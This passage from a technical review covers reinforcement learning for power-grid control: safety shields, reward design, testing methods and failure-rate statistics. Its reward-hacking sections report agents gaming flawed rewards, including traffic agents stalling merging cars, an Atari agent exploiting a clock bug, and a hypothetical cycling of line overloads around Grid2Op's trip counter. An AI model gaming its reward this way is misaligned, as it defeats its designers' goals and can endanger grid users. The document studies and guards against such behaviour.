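*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses a simulator to check line loading. A learned policy proposes either no action or the disconnection of one line. Grid2Op simulates the proposal one step ahead, and the check blocks it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. According to the paper's appendix, the controller then does nothing, although the main text describes a search for the closest safe action.

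Malik trained the agents with PPO on the 14-substation grid. The table shows averages over 20 tests, each of which included a forced line outage and lasted up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| PPO with the check | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with the check | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

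Malik concludes that architecture improves safety and generalization more than increasingly complex rewards do. The check clearly helped ordinary PPO survive longer. But the hierarchical controller's check blocked only one action every four tests, so most of the controller's advantage must have come from its policy. The outage tests do not include that policy without the check.

The check also failed to keep PPO within the line limits, as the average peak of 1.14 shows. Doing nothing is not a safe fallback if the outage has already overloaded a line. The rule can even block a useful action. If an action would lower a line from 1.2 to 1.05, the check rejects it because 1.05 is above 0.98, and the line stays at 1.2. A better rule would also accept actions that reduce the overload compared with doing nothing.

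Malik then tested the controllers on a larger grid without retraining. All four variants survived all 200 steps, including PPO without a check. Its highest loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full hierarchical controller, which had 12.4 actions blocked per test. These results contradict the paper's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning is insufficient. Malik also doesn't explain how a network trained to choose among 20 lines can choose among the larger grid's lines without changes to its outputs.

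None of the experiments compares different rewards, so they cannot show that architecture matters more than the reward. The reward Malik used still penalizes overloads and grid collapse, and the policy may have learned much of its safe behavior from those penalties.

### A two-stage check for frequency control

Shamseldein's controller, whose reward gives cost too much weight relative to frequency, has a separate two-stage check for use after training. The first stage, which takes about 2 milliseconds, limits each generator's change to 300 MW per 0.1-second step, checks that voltages are between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, and uses a linear estimate to compare line flows with the lines' emergency ratings. The second stage treats all generators as one large machine, simulates the frequency for one second, and rejects an action if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz or change faster than 0.5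 Hz per second. If either stage rejects an action, conventional automatic generation control takes over.

At first, the check rejected every action. The neural network was choosing a complete set of generator outputs at each step, which caused jumps of several gigawatts. Shamseldein changed it to output small adjustments and added a penalty on large changes during training. The rejection rate then fell to about 1%. The check alone had not made the learned controller usable, and the solution required another penalty with its own weight.

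The rejection rate also depended strongly on the grid's inertia, which slows changes in frequency. The main tests used a version of the grid in which 30% of the generators behaved like wind turbines, which provide little inertia.

| Generators changed | Inertia constant | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 s | 99.9% |
| 15% | 4.1 s | 99.9% |
| 30% | 3.1 s | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.1 s | 11.5% |

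On the original grid, the check rejected 999 of the learned controller's 1,000 actions, so the conventional controller was operating the grid almost all the time. Shamseldein attributes the rejections to the learned controller having been trained to control the low-inertia grid. That explanation may be incomplete, because the training data covered inertia constants from 3 to 8 seconds, a range that includes the original grid's value. The grid remained stable in these tests, but with so few of the learned controller's actions accepted, that is little evidence of how well it performs.

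The linear estimate of line flows was accurate for the tested changes in generation, with a maximum error of 3.3 MW for a 300 MW change. Shamseldein recommends a safety margin of about 10 MW. The frequency model has a larger gap because it treats all generators as one machine, so it cannot detect regions of the grid oscillating against each other. Neither stage can detect an approaching voltage collapse. Tests of line outages were inconclusive because the power-flow solver failed in 19 of 20 cases.

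### What the reward still has to do

A separate component is most useful for limits that it can calculate accurately and whose violations it can correct immediately, such as a generator's maximum output or a battery's state of charge. If these limits are removed from the reward, the designer doesn't have to find weights for them that work at every price. But the reward still has to rank the safe actions. In the town, a cap of 100 MW permits both the cheapest safe dispatch, at €5,000 an hour, and the most expensive, at €9,000.

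The component also needs a definition of safety, which involves the same choices as the original specification. Shamseldein sets the lower frequency limit at 59.4 Hz, where the simulated grid starts to disconnect customers, so the check leaves no margin. A limit of 59.5 Hz would reject actions earlier and give the conventional controller more time to respond. Su and colleagues recommend such margins, along with fallbacks, because model errors can cause violations even with methods that guarantee safety in theory.

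The definition must also cover a long enough period. With 240 MW on the city's three lines and the gas plant switched off, the state passes a one-step check because the line loadings are 0.8. If a line then fails and the plant takes an hour to start, the controller may be unable to relieve the other two lines before they trip. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if the controller can keep the system safe from then until the end of the episode. Checking this on a large grid requires simulating many possible outages and responses, while a reward can at least teach the agent about delayed failures it encounters in training.

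When no safe action exists, the component has to choose between unsafe ones. After a severe outage, the remaining options might be to leave a line at 110% of its limit for ten minutes or to disconnect 10 MW of customers. A rule that only labels actions safe or unsafe does not rank them. The designer has to specify how much overload is equivalent to one megawatt-hour of lost supply, whether that figure goes into the reward or the fallback.

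## How a high reward can hide poor grid operation

An agent can earn a high reward while running the grid badly, because the reward only approximates what the operator wants. A side bonus may outweigh the main goal, the simulator may understate the consequences of failures, or the reward may leave out an important quantity or part of the grid. The training data may also lack the conditions in which the policy fails. The training curve can look good in all these cases, so the designer has to check other measurements too.

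### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means gaining high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward R, which captures everything the designer wants, from a proxy R̃, which the agent trains on. If J_R(π) and J_R̃(π) are the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards, the proxy is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ with

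J_R̃(π′) > J_R̃(π) but J_R(π′) < J_R(π)

A change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no change of policy can do this, the proxy is *unhackable*.

This standard is very strict. Suppose three policies earn 0, 5 and 10 points on the proxy and 0, 1 and 10 on the true reward. Both rewards rank the policies in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable if the agent can choose only among these three. But an agent can also randomise between policies, which makes the proxy hackable. If it follows the best policy on 45% of days and the worst on the rest, it averages 4.5 points on both rewards. Switching to the middle policy then raises the proxy return to 5 but lowers the true return to 1.

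Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent can use any randomised policy, a proxy that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, so a designer who cannot write down the true reward has to work with a hackable proxy. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, which is one argument for choosing from a short list of policies. But the designer would need to know the true reward to check whether a proxy is unhackable.

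Under a later definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a proxy reward correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

For a grid, the natural base policy is the way operators run it today. A controller that saves 5% on redispatch improves on that policy even if a better controller would save 8%, but it is almost certainly worse than current operation if it also doubles the energy not supplied. Operators can make this comparison without a formula for the true reward, by checking cost, energy not supplied and time outside limits one at a time. A proxy's correlation with good operation is less reassuring, because it reflects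 the situations that occur under current operation, where overloads are rare. A proxy can therefore correlate well with good operation and still score overloads wrongly.

### Evidence from outside power systems

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran early systematic experiments on reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on these rewards and measured how well each agent did on the true reward.

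| Flaw in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right quantities | 4 | 1 |
| A different quantity in place of the intended one | 4 | 3 |
| Only part of the system measured | 1 | 1 |

Larger neural networks typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge cars onto a highway smoothly. Those with larger networks stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast.

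Wrong weights did the least damage in this comparison, but nine rewards are too few for a firm conclusion. One of the three apparently harmless cases also looked worse when Pan and colleagues trained the Atari agent for longer, because its true reward rose at first and then fell. Finer control of the cars in the traffic task also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. A grid designer who switches to a larger network, or lets the agent adjust generators in smaller steps, should therefore check the reward again even if it worked before.

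Few cases have been documented on power grids. The controller that kept the opponent's target lines disconnected in the 2026 competition exploited a flaw in the rules, but its developers chose that trick; an agent didn't learn it. The closest learned example is PowerZooJax's distribution agent, which curtailed far more demand than it saved in losses. Most other failures are inferred from what published formulas and simulator rules would allow, which is weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

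### A bonus for doing nothing

Designers have good reason to want an agent that does nothing when no line is near its limit. On the 14-substation grid, van der Sar and colleagues found that agents allowed to act whenever a line passed 80% of its limit survived less than 9% of steps, while agents allowed to act only above 95% survived 84%.

One agent in the survey, LJNAgent-2024, receives the worst-line reward, which is never above 2, plus 4 points on every step when it does nothing. An illegal action or a collapse gives −10 instead. Suppose the most heavily loaded line is at 1.3 and an action would bring it down to 0.5. On that step, doing nothing earns 2 − 2.6 + 4 = 3.4 points, while acting earns 1.5.

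The later steps correct this error if the relief lasts. Once the line is at 0.5, the agent can do nothing again and earn 5.5 points per step, so it loses the bonus only once by acting. Postponing that loss by one step gains the agent 4 × (1 − γ), or 0.04 points at γ = 0.99, but forgoes an improvement of 2.1 points in the loading term. The agent therefore does better to act at once. At γ = 0.9, waiting gains 0.4 points. The agent would still clear the large overload, but it would not reduce a loading from 1.15 to 1.00, because that would improve the reward by only 0.3.

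Temporary relief is harder to justify. Lowering a line's loading from 1.05 to 0.96 improves the loading term by 0.18 points per step. Even without discounting, the relief must last 23 steps, almost two hours, to make up for the lost bonus. A designer can use the same arithmetic to choose a bonus. If an action should be worth taking when it gains 0.1 points per step for an hour, the bonus must be below 12 × 0.1 = 1.2.

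An activation threshold can limit the harm or make it worse, depending on whether the agent also receives the rewards for the steps between its decisions, when no line is above the threshold. With those rewards, the agent benefits from having cleared the overload. Without them, it receives the bonus only while a line is above the threshold, so it loses the bonus by clearing the overload.

The agent also has a strong reason to avoid a collapse, since it would lose all its later bonuses, but this doesn't protect individual lines. If the agent does nothing about a line at 1.05, and the line trips while the remaining lines stay below 0.9, the agent earns more than 5.1 points per later step. Switching to bring the line down to 0.96 would earn only 4.08. The formula favours letting the line trip because it does not count disconnected lines.

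The bonus did not stop the agent from winning a 2023 L2RPN competition, but other parts of the system helped. Its developers first trained it to imitate an expert program, and a separate optimiser handled redispatch. The greedy search for good actions used a reward without the bonus. Van der Sar and colleagues list no public code for the agent and did not test its reward, so the effect of the bonus alone is unclear.

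*Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* describes a later system that uses rules to limit when it acts. It looks for a remedy when the highest loading passes about 0.99, restores the original topology when that loading is below about 0.9, and otherwise does nothing.

To check whether a bonus is too large, the designer can list every step where a line was overloaded and the agent did nothing, then simulate the other available actions. If many of those actions would have relieved the line safely, the agent is probably waiting for the bonus.

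### Overloads that the simulator forgives

Human operators act to stop a line from overheating, but Grid2Op by default lets a line stay overloaded for three consecutive steps before disconnecting it. After a waiting period, the agent can reconnect the line undamaged.

An agent could exploit the step counter by loading a line to 1.3 for three steps, lowering it to 0.99 for one step, and repeating this all day. The line would never trip, although it would be overloaded 75% of the time. Heat in a line grows with the square of the current, and the average squared loading is (3 × 1.3² + 0.99²) / 4 = 1.51. A steady loading of 1.23 would produce the same heat. A real line could sag or be damaged, but a reward of 1 point per step survived would give this policy a perfect score.

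This pattern is hypothetical, but agents in other simulators have found similar gaps. In the Atari task, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they collected the reward without flying.

On grids, published results already show how survival can hide overloads. Van der Sar and colleagues combined the best design choices from their experiments into one agent and tested it against an opponent on the 14-substation grid:

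| Agent | Steps survived | Steps overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 6.0% | 0.68% |
| Combined design, small set of actions | 8.6% | 1.29% |
| Combined design, larger set of actions | 8.4% | 0.69% |

The version with the small set of actions is best if survival is the only measure. It kept the grid running about two hours longer in a month than the version with the larger set, but the grid was overloaded almost twice as often. Restoring the original reward left the overload rate at 1.29%, so the reward did not cause the extra overloads, and the smaller set of actions probably did. This is not reward hacking, but it shows that a designer who relies on survival can pick the wrong agent.

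If an agent exploited the trip rule, most of its overloads would last exactly three steps, and few would last one or two. Natural overloads should vary more in duration. If this pattern appears in the data, the designer can replace the step counter with a model of line temperature, which removes the advantage of briefly dipping below the limit.

### What line loading cannot show

A reward based on line loading can miss blackouts caused by voltage problems. The collapse in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was mainly a voltage failure. Operators had taken steps to calm oscillations in the grid, which also raised the voltage, according to the October 2025 factual report by an expert panel for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. High voltage then caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. The report did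 not attribute the blackout to a learning controller.

Low line loading can contribute to high voltage, because a long high-voltage line that carries little current produces more reactive power than it uses. Suppose an action on a 400-kilovolt grid lowers the highest loading from 0.6 to 0.3, and the voltage rises from 1.04 to 1.08 per unit. The worst-line reward rises from 1.4 to 1.7, although the voltage is now above the European limit of 1.05 for indefinite operation. If protection systems then disconnect generators, the agent observes their loss only through the change in flows, which may look like a further drop in loading.

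In the L2RPN environments, the simulator handles voltage, so adding a voltage penalty would not be enough. The designer would also need a simulator in which generators disconnect at high voltage, and would have to give the agent actions that can lower the voltage.

Rewards can also leave out who bears the harm. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns that an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if this improved grid performance.

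To find what the reward is missing, the designer can save policies throughout training and compare them on measurements outside the reward. For a transmission grid, these should include the highest voltage, the spare generating reserve, the number of generators that disconnect and the energy not supplied in each district. If one of these gets steadily worse as the reward rises, the agent may be increasing its reward by making that measurement worse. The method works only for conditions that the simulator models. In Grid2Op, for example, a designer could not count on seeing a voltage collapse like Spain's.

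### Rewards that cover only part of the grid

Large grids have several operators, and each might train an agent on the limits in its own area. Suppose a line in area A is at 1.1 times its limit and a line in neighbouring area B is at 0.95. A's agent splits a substation, which lowers the loading on A's line to 0.9 but raises it on B's to 1.2. If the penalty equals the amount by which loading exceeds the limit, A's reward improves by 0.1, but the total penalty for both areas doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

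One remedy is to reward each agent for how much its action changes a grid-wide score, compared with doing nothing. For the split, A's agent would then receive −0.1 instead of +0.1. This method requires an extra simulation at every step, and the operators have to share data. Without shared data during training, B can still detect the problem by recording its line loadings just after each switching action in A. If those loadings tend to rise when A's reward rises, A's agent is shifting its overloads onto B's lines.

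Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied a related question at RAND: what happens when only some operators use AI. They adapted an existing game in which generators decide how much power to produce and *load aggregators*, companies that manage demand for many consumers, decide how much to use. Each generator's payoff is

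uᵢ = −(αᵢ Pᵢ² + βᵢ Pᵢ) − λ · |total demand and losses − total generation|

Pᵢ is the generator's output, αᵢ and βᵢ determine its production cost, and λ is the weight of the penalty for grid-wide imbalance. An aggregator's reward is the benefit of its consumption minus the same penalty.

In each round, the simulation picks one operator at random to update its decision. The operator usually chooses an action with a high payoff but sometimes chooses one with a low payoff. Operators with AI can consider every possible action, while those without it consider only actions close to their current one. The team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each number of AI-enabled operators tested (1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 of each type). They measured *social welfare*, the total benefit of consumption minus production costs and the imbalance penalty.

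With one AI-enabled operator of each type, welfare rose slowly towards its maximum, which was near zero. With three, it rose faster and stayed fairly stable. With more than three, it rose even faster, but as the number of AI-enabled operators grew, more simulations then fell to a much worse stable state, at about −4.5 million, and none recovered. Operators without AI acted as a buffer, because their occasional mistakes were small enough for others to correct.

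When the team restricted AI-enabled operators to nearby actions as well, welfare in the simulations settled at about −970,000. This avoided the worst outcome but was still far below the roughly −15,000 reached with one or three AI-enabled operators of each type. Giving AI-enabled operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of choosing the best action did not cause the same drop.

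Every payoff in the game includes the grid-wide imbalance. If one operator changes its decision and the others do not, social welfare changes by exactly as much as that operator's payoff. The drop therefore does not prove that local rewards harm the grid. Tapia and colleagues attribute it to large mistakes by operators with a wide range of actions, so rewards that agree with the common good were not enough to prevent it. Limiting how far each agent can move in one step addresses these mistakes directly, though the results with nearby actions suggest that too tight a limit also hurts performance.

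The study is an exploratory working paper without formal peer review, and its model has no line overloads or cascading failures. Its AI-enabled operators follow a fixed formula and do not learn. The team also could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and suggests that starting conditions or parameters may have differed. The exact number of AI-enabled operators at which trouble begins is therefore weak evidence about real grids.

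### Conditions missing from the training data

Even a well-designed reward can give a misleading score if the agent never trains on the conditions that matter. RAND warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions in an emergency, such as a natural disaster, that its training data represent poorly. Such gaps are likely when the data cover only a few years. If a certain kind of heat wave occurs in one year out of ten, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that three years of data contain none.

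Suppose the most heavily loaded line normally peaks at 0.9 of its rating. In a heat wave, air conditioning raises the flow by 15%, and hot air lowers the line's rating by 10%. The loading rises to 0.9 × 1.15 / 0.9 = 1.15. The reward formula penalizes this overload correctly, but the agent has never had to respond to one, so its neural network has to extrapolate from milder days. A high average return does not rule out failure in heat waves. If they make up 1% of days, a policy that fails on all of them and on no others still succeeds on 99% of days.

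On data from a real grid, El Manyari and colleagues' planner also did worse on days after its training period than on days within it.

The activation threshold also determines which conditions an agent trains on. Van der Sar and colleagues trained agents with different thresholds and tested them all at 0.9. Agents trained at 0.9 survived 59% of steps. Those trained at 0.99 survived only 33%, perhaps because they had made few decisions at loadings between 0.9 and 0.99. But agents trained at 0.8, which could also act in that range during training, survived only 26%. Training that covers the test conditions is therefore not enough, and too many decisions at lower loadings may interfere with learning to handle higher ones.

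Once the controller is in operation, the designer can count how often demand, weather, line ratings and outages fall outside the ranges in the training data. Combinations of these conditions need a separate check, because high demand, low wind and a line out for maintenance may each be common in the data but never occur together.

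## Testing a reward before relying on the policy

A designer can find some of these problems by checking the reward before training. Others appear only in a trained policy's behaviour, and a few only on live data. The table lists the tests in the order a designer would run them.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Rank sample trajectories | The reward contradicts the operators | Whether an agent can learn from the reward |
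| Check the formula for common errors | Missing, duplicated or misleading terms | How much harm they cause |
| Score the trained policy on separate measures | A higher reward came with worse operation | Harms that nobody measures |
| Compare with simple and conventional controllers | Whether learning added anything | Whether the best controller is safe enough |
| Vary the weights and the conditions | Sudden changes in behaviour | Behaviour outside the tested range |
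| Simulate many months | An upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that the simulator cannot produce |
| Run on live data without control | Data faults, delays, unfamiliar conditions | How the grid would have responded |

### Ranking trajectories before training

A *trajectory* is the record of the grid's states and the actions taken during one run. Operators may struggle to score an evening's operation, but they can often say which of two evenings went better. The designer can therefore ask them to rank a few trajectories and check whether the reward gives the same order.

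The town needs 150 MW and has a 100 MW line. Remote power costs €20 per MWh and local power costs €60. We assume the line can safely carry 120 MW for a whole evening. The first reward is minus the operating cost, minus €50 per MWh of overload. The table shows four possible six-hour evenings, the operators' ranking of them, and each evening's total undiscounted reward under three versions of the formula.

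| Evening | Operators' rank | First reward | Undelivered energy added | Emergency rating added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: line at 100 MW throughout | 1 | −30,000 | −30,000 | −30,000 |
| B: line at 110 MW throughout | 2 | −30,600 | −30,600 | −30,600 |
| C: four 15-minute periods at 150 MW, otherwise 100 MW | 3 | −30,500 | −30,500 | −33,500 |
| D: 50 MW of customers disconnected for one hour, line at 100 MW | 4 | −27,000 | −277,000 | −277,000 |

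The first reward gives its best score to D, the evening that the operators consider worst, because disconnecting customers saves fuel and carries no penalty. Charging €5,000 per MWh of undelivered energy gives D the lowest score. C still scores slightly above B, although its overloads go far beyond the emergency rating. Charging an extra €100 for each MWh above 120 MW puts C below B.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. If there are no ties, it is

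(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. Four evenings make six pairs. The first reward agrees with the operators on two of them and scores −0.33. The second agrees on five and scores 0.67, and the third scores 1. All the trajectories should start from the same state. Otherwise, potential-based shaping can change the score even though it does not change the best policy.

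A reward can get a perfect score with the wrong weights. In the last column, any charge above €130 per MWh of undelivered energy would put D last, although estimates of the value of lost load are in the thousands of euros. To narrow the range of possible charges, the designer needs closer comparisons, such as one between a very short disconnection and a long overload.

Evidence that the score helps designers comes from small studies outside power systems. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw an expert's preferences for 15 pairs of video clips and the return of each clip, and six people also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other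 five. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were about 20 percentage points. People with the score adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it, so the score saved little work.

### Sanity checks from autonomous driving

Rewards for self-driving cars pose a similar problem, because a rare crash has to outweigh many small gains in speed or comfort. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks and applied them to published rewards. One check compares rankings, as above. Of the nine rewards they could test this way, seven scored a car that crashed halfway to its destination higher than a car that stayed parked.

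Another check measures how much risk a reward accepts. The designer compares a safe choice with a gamble and finds the probability p of success at which both have the same expected return:

G(safe) = p · G(gamble succeeds) + (1 − p) · G(gamble fails)

In the city with three 100 MW lines, respecting the N-1 limit costs an extra €38,400 a day. Exceeding it saves that money but risks the two-hour outage, which costs €2.4 million at €5,000 per MWh. The two choices have the same expected cost when the chance of a blackout is 1.6% a day, so exceeding the limit would earn a higher expected reward even if it caused a blackout every nine weeks on average. Operators can judge whether that blackout rate is acceptable much more easily than they can judge a penalty weight.

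When Knox and colleagues ran this check on the nine driving rewards, none required a car to be safer than they estimated drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 to be.

The other six checks also carry over to grids:

| Check | Question for a grid reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a method, such as leaving the topology alone, instead of an outcome? |
| Loopholes | If the designer edits a bad habit out of a recorded trajectory, does the return fall? |
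| Missing outcomes | Does each item in the specification appear in the reward or in a separately enforced limit? |
| Redundant terms | Do two terms charge for the same thing, such as fuel and the energy lost in lines? |
| Trial and error | Did the designer change the reward because it measured the wrong thing, or only because the agent scored badly? |
| Incomplete description | Does the documentation give the reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode? |

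Finding shaping or loopholes suggests a fault in the reward unless the designer can justify the term. Knox and colleagues treat the last four checks as warnings. For a grid, the description should also include the activation threshold and the opponent's attack rate, since both change what the agent learns.

Trial and error is the hardest of these to avoid. All eight teams that described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues had used it. It can overfit the reward to one algorithm, one length of training and one set of scenarios. An automated search over reward designs carries the same risk. The designer should therefore reserve some scenarios for the final tests and not use them to choose the weights.

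### Measures kept out of the reward

After training, separate code should score the policy in physical units and euros. Some of these measures will overlap with terms in the reward, but the code should not reuse the reward's formulas or weights, or it will repeat their errors.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Energy not supplied | MWh in each district, including an assumed outage length after a collapse |
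| Worst overload | The highest ρ, and the longest unbroken time above the limit, for each line |
| N-1 breaches | The hours in which losing one component would push the grid outside its limits |
| Switching | The number of operations of each breaker |
| Cost | Euros spent on redispatch, curtailment and losses |

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* reports an overload rate, the share of time steps with at least one overloaded line. This rate doesn't measure how many lines are overloaded or by how much, so a time step with one line at 1.01 times its limit counts the same as a time step with ten lines at 1.5 times theirs. Su and colleagues recommend also reporting the average and worst size of each violation, and the time the controller takes to choose an action.

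One success rate is not enough to test a reward, because an agent can meet one safety limit while violating another. In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of the East China Grid, three of the tested agents solved every frequency problem in the test cases but left 68, 86 and 16 cases with line flows above their limits.

Total reward is also a poor substitute for these measures, even for comparing policies trained on the same formula. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), three controllers on a 118-substation grid earned average rewards of about 24,000, 85,000 and 137,000 and survived 113, 435 and 718 steps, respectively. They earned about 210, 194 and 192 points per step, so almost all of the difference in total reward came from how long each controller kept the grid running. The totals contain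 little information about how well each controller ran the grid during that time.

### Baselines

A trained policy should first be compared with doing nothing. In tests by Zetto and colleagues, a grid with no agent acting on it kept running for 847 of 8,064 steps, or 10.5% of a four-week episode. An agent trained with deep Q-learning lasted only 1.1%, so its actions did more harm than good. PPO with redispatch reached 20.7%, and the AlphaZero-type agent about 93%. Without the do-nothing result, a reader might attribute the 1.1% to a very difficult task rather than a harmful policy.

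A fixed action is another useful baseline. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called Grid Mind to correct voltages on a 14-bus grid and reported promising results on tens of thousands of simulated scenarios. A later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), explains that the agent had learned two sets of generator voltage settings, one or the other of which worked in every scenario. The standard grid model sets three generators above the permitted 1.05 per unit, so every episode began with voltages that were too high. A rule with two settings would have done as well. Testing on so many scenarios could not show this because they were all nearly the same problem.

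A greedy rule that searches the available actions is harder to beat. On the 14-substation grid in the Gibbs priors study, the learned policy performed about as well as the greedy rule but took 0.9 milliseconds per decision instead of 184. Both are fast enough for a controller that acts every five minutes, so the difference matters only on larger grids or when the controller has to examine many more actions. On the 118-substation grid, the learned policy survived about four times as long as PPO, but an existing specialised controller survived even longer.

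The comparison with a conventional solver depends on what data the solver is given. If it is given the actual demand for the whole month, its result is the lowest cost that any controller could achieve under the same model. A fair comparison with the agent requires a solver that is given only the forecasts available at each step. Both solvers should use the same limits and the same set of actions as the agent. If the learned controller has a safety check, the other controllers should have it too, or the comparison will attribute the check's effect to the policy.

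### Varying the weights and the conditions

A designer should know how close each weight is to a threshold where behaviour changes abruptly. The town's penalty of €50 per MWh is only €10 above its threshold, so the full 50 MW overload returns if the price of local power rises from €60 to €71 per MWh. A conventional solver can find such thresholds before training.

The trained agent needs a separate test because it learns imperfectly. The designer can halve and double one weight at a time, retrain, and plot each independent measure against the weight. One weight can stay fixed because the best policy depends only on the ratios between weights. For RL2Grid's three-part reward, that leaves five designs, including the original. With ten random seeds per design and 48 hours per run, the test takes 100 days of computing, which can be split across many machines. A jump in a measure counts as real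 only if it is clearly larger than the spread between seeds. Changing one weight at a time also misses interactions between weights.

Published studies seldom provide this information. RL2Grid weights spare line capacity three times as heavily as survival. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, use the same formula with weights of 1.0 for survival and 0.5 each for overloads and cost, so survival counts twice as much as line capacity. They chose these weights with a grid search, which tries many combinations, but do not report how agents behaved under the others. Their main comparison does use 50 independent runs per method, whereas five is common in this field.

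To test the policy under other conditions, the designer keeps it fixed and makes the problem harder in small steps, for example by cutting all line limits by 5%, 10% and 15%. The stress tests in PowerZooJax also kept the policy fixed but used a single cut. If overloads rise gradually, operators get some warning as conditions worsen, but if they rise suddenly, the policy needs a strict boundary on when it may act. Further tests should add noise to measurements, delay the agent's actions and take lines out for maintenance.

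A test on an unseen grid checks the policy, but the reward may also need to change for that grid. One topology agent from 2020 had a collapse penalty of 200 and earned up to 1 point per line on each step. That penalty equals 10 steps at the maximum reward on a grid with 20 lines, but only about one on a grid with 186. Designers should repeat the ranking test on a larger grid before retraining the agent there.

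### How many failure-free months are enough

Suppose a policy completes 12 simulated months without a blackout. This does not establish that blackouts happen less than once a year, because a policy with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate of one every T months, the chance of seeing none in n months is

e^(−n/T)

To claim with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in T months, the designer needs to test the policy on about 3T independent months without seeing a failure. If failures occurred once every T months on average, the chance of seeing none in that many months would be about 5%.

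| Claim: less than one failure in | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36 months | 56 months | 57 months |
| 10 years | 360 months | 553 months | 570 months |
| 100 years | 3,595 months | 5,527 months | 5,693 months |

Simulating 360 months in five-minute steps takes about eight hours on one processor if each power-flow calculation takes 10 milliseconds. Checking the loss of each of 186 lines at every step raises that to about two months.

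The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The policy, the reward and the definition of a failure stay fixed throughout the test.
- Nobody has used the test months to tune the policy.
- The months are independent and resemble real operation.
- The simulator can produce every kind of failure that the claim covers.

The third assumption is often false. If a designer generates 360 months by reshuffling three years of weather, the test contains only three independent summers.

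Testing dangerous events directly can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose blackouts can only follow the loss of a major line, which happens once a year. To claim fewer than one blackout in ten years, the designer must show that the policy fails after fewer than 10% of these losses. That takes 29 successful tests with different starting conditions, instead of 360 months of testing. But the claim also depends on how often major lines are lost and on the assumption that nothing else causes a blackout.

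By this measure, the published tests are small. Malik's hierarchical controller survived all 20 outage tests, which supports a failure rate of at most 14% per outage. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' 2026 competition controller completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios, so it failed about once every 11 weeks against that competition's opponent. Both figures are weak evidence about failures in ordinary operation, where outages are less frequent.

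### Use in real control rooms

Operators can next run the policy on live data and record its proposals without carrying them out. This shows whether measurements arrive on time and how often conditions fall outside the training data. Operators still need the simulator to estimate how the grid would have reacted, with the same errors as before.

The best-known trial of reinforcement learning for grid control began with Grid Mind, whose developers work at GEIRI North America, a research institute affiliated with State Grid, China's largest grid company. Slides by Shi and Wang, *Grid Mind* (2019), describe tests on simulated grids with 14 and 200 buses. In their design, a supervisor verifies each suggested action before it reaches the grid. They expected the agent to assist operators in the medium term.

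The team later installed a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu province. It exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and took under 20 milliseconds to calculate actions to correct voltages and reduce losses. The team evaluated it through numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, so the reported improvements are the team's own calculations, not independent measurements of the grid before and after.

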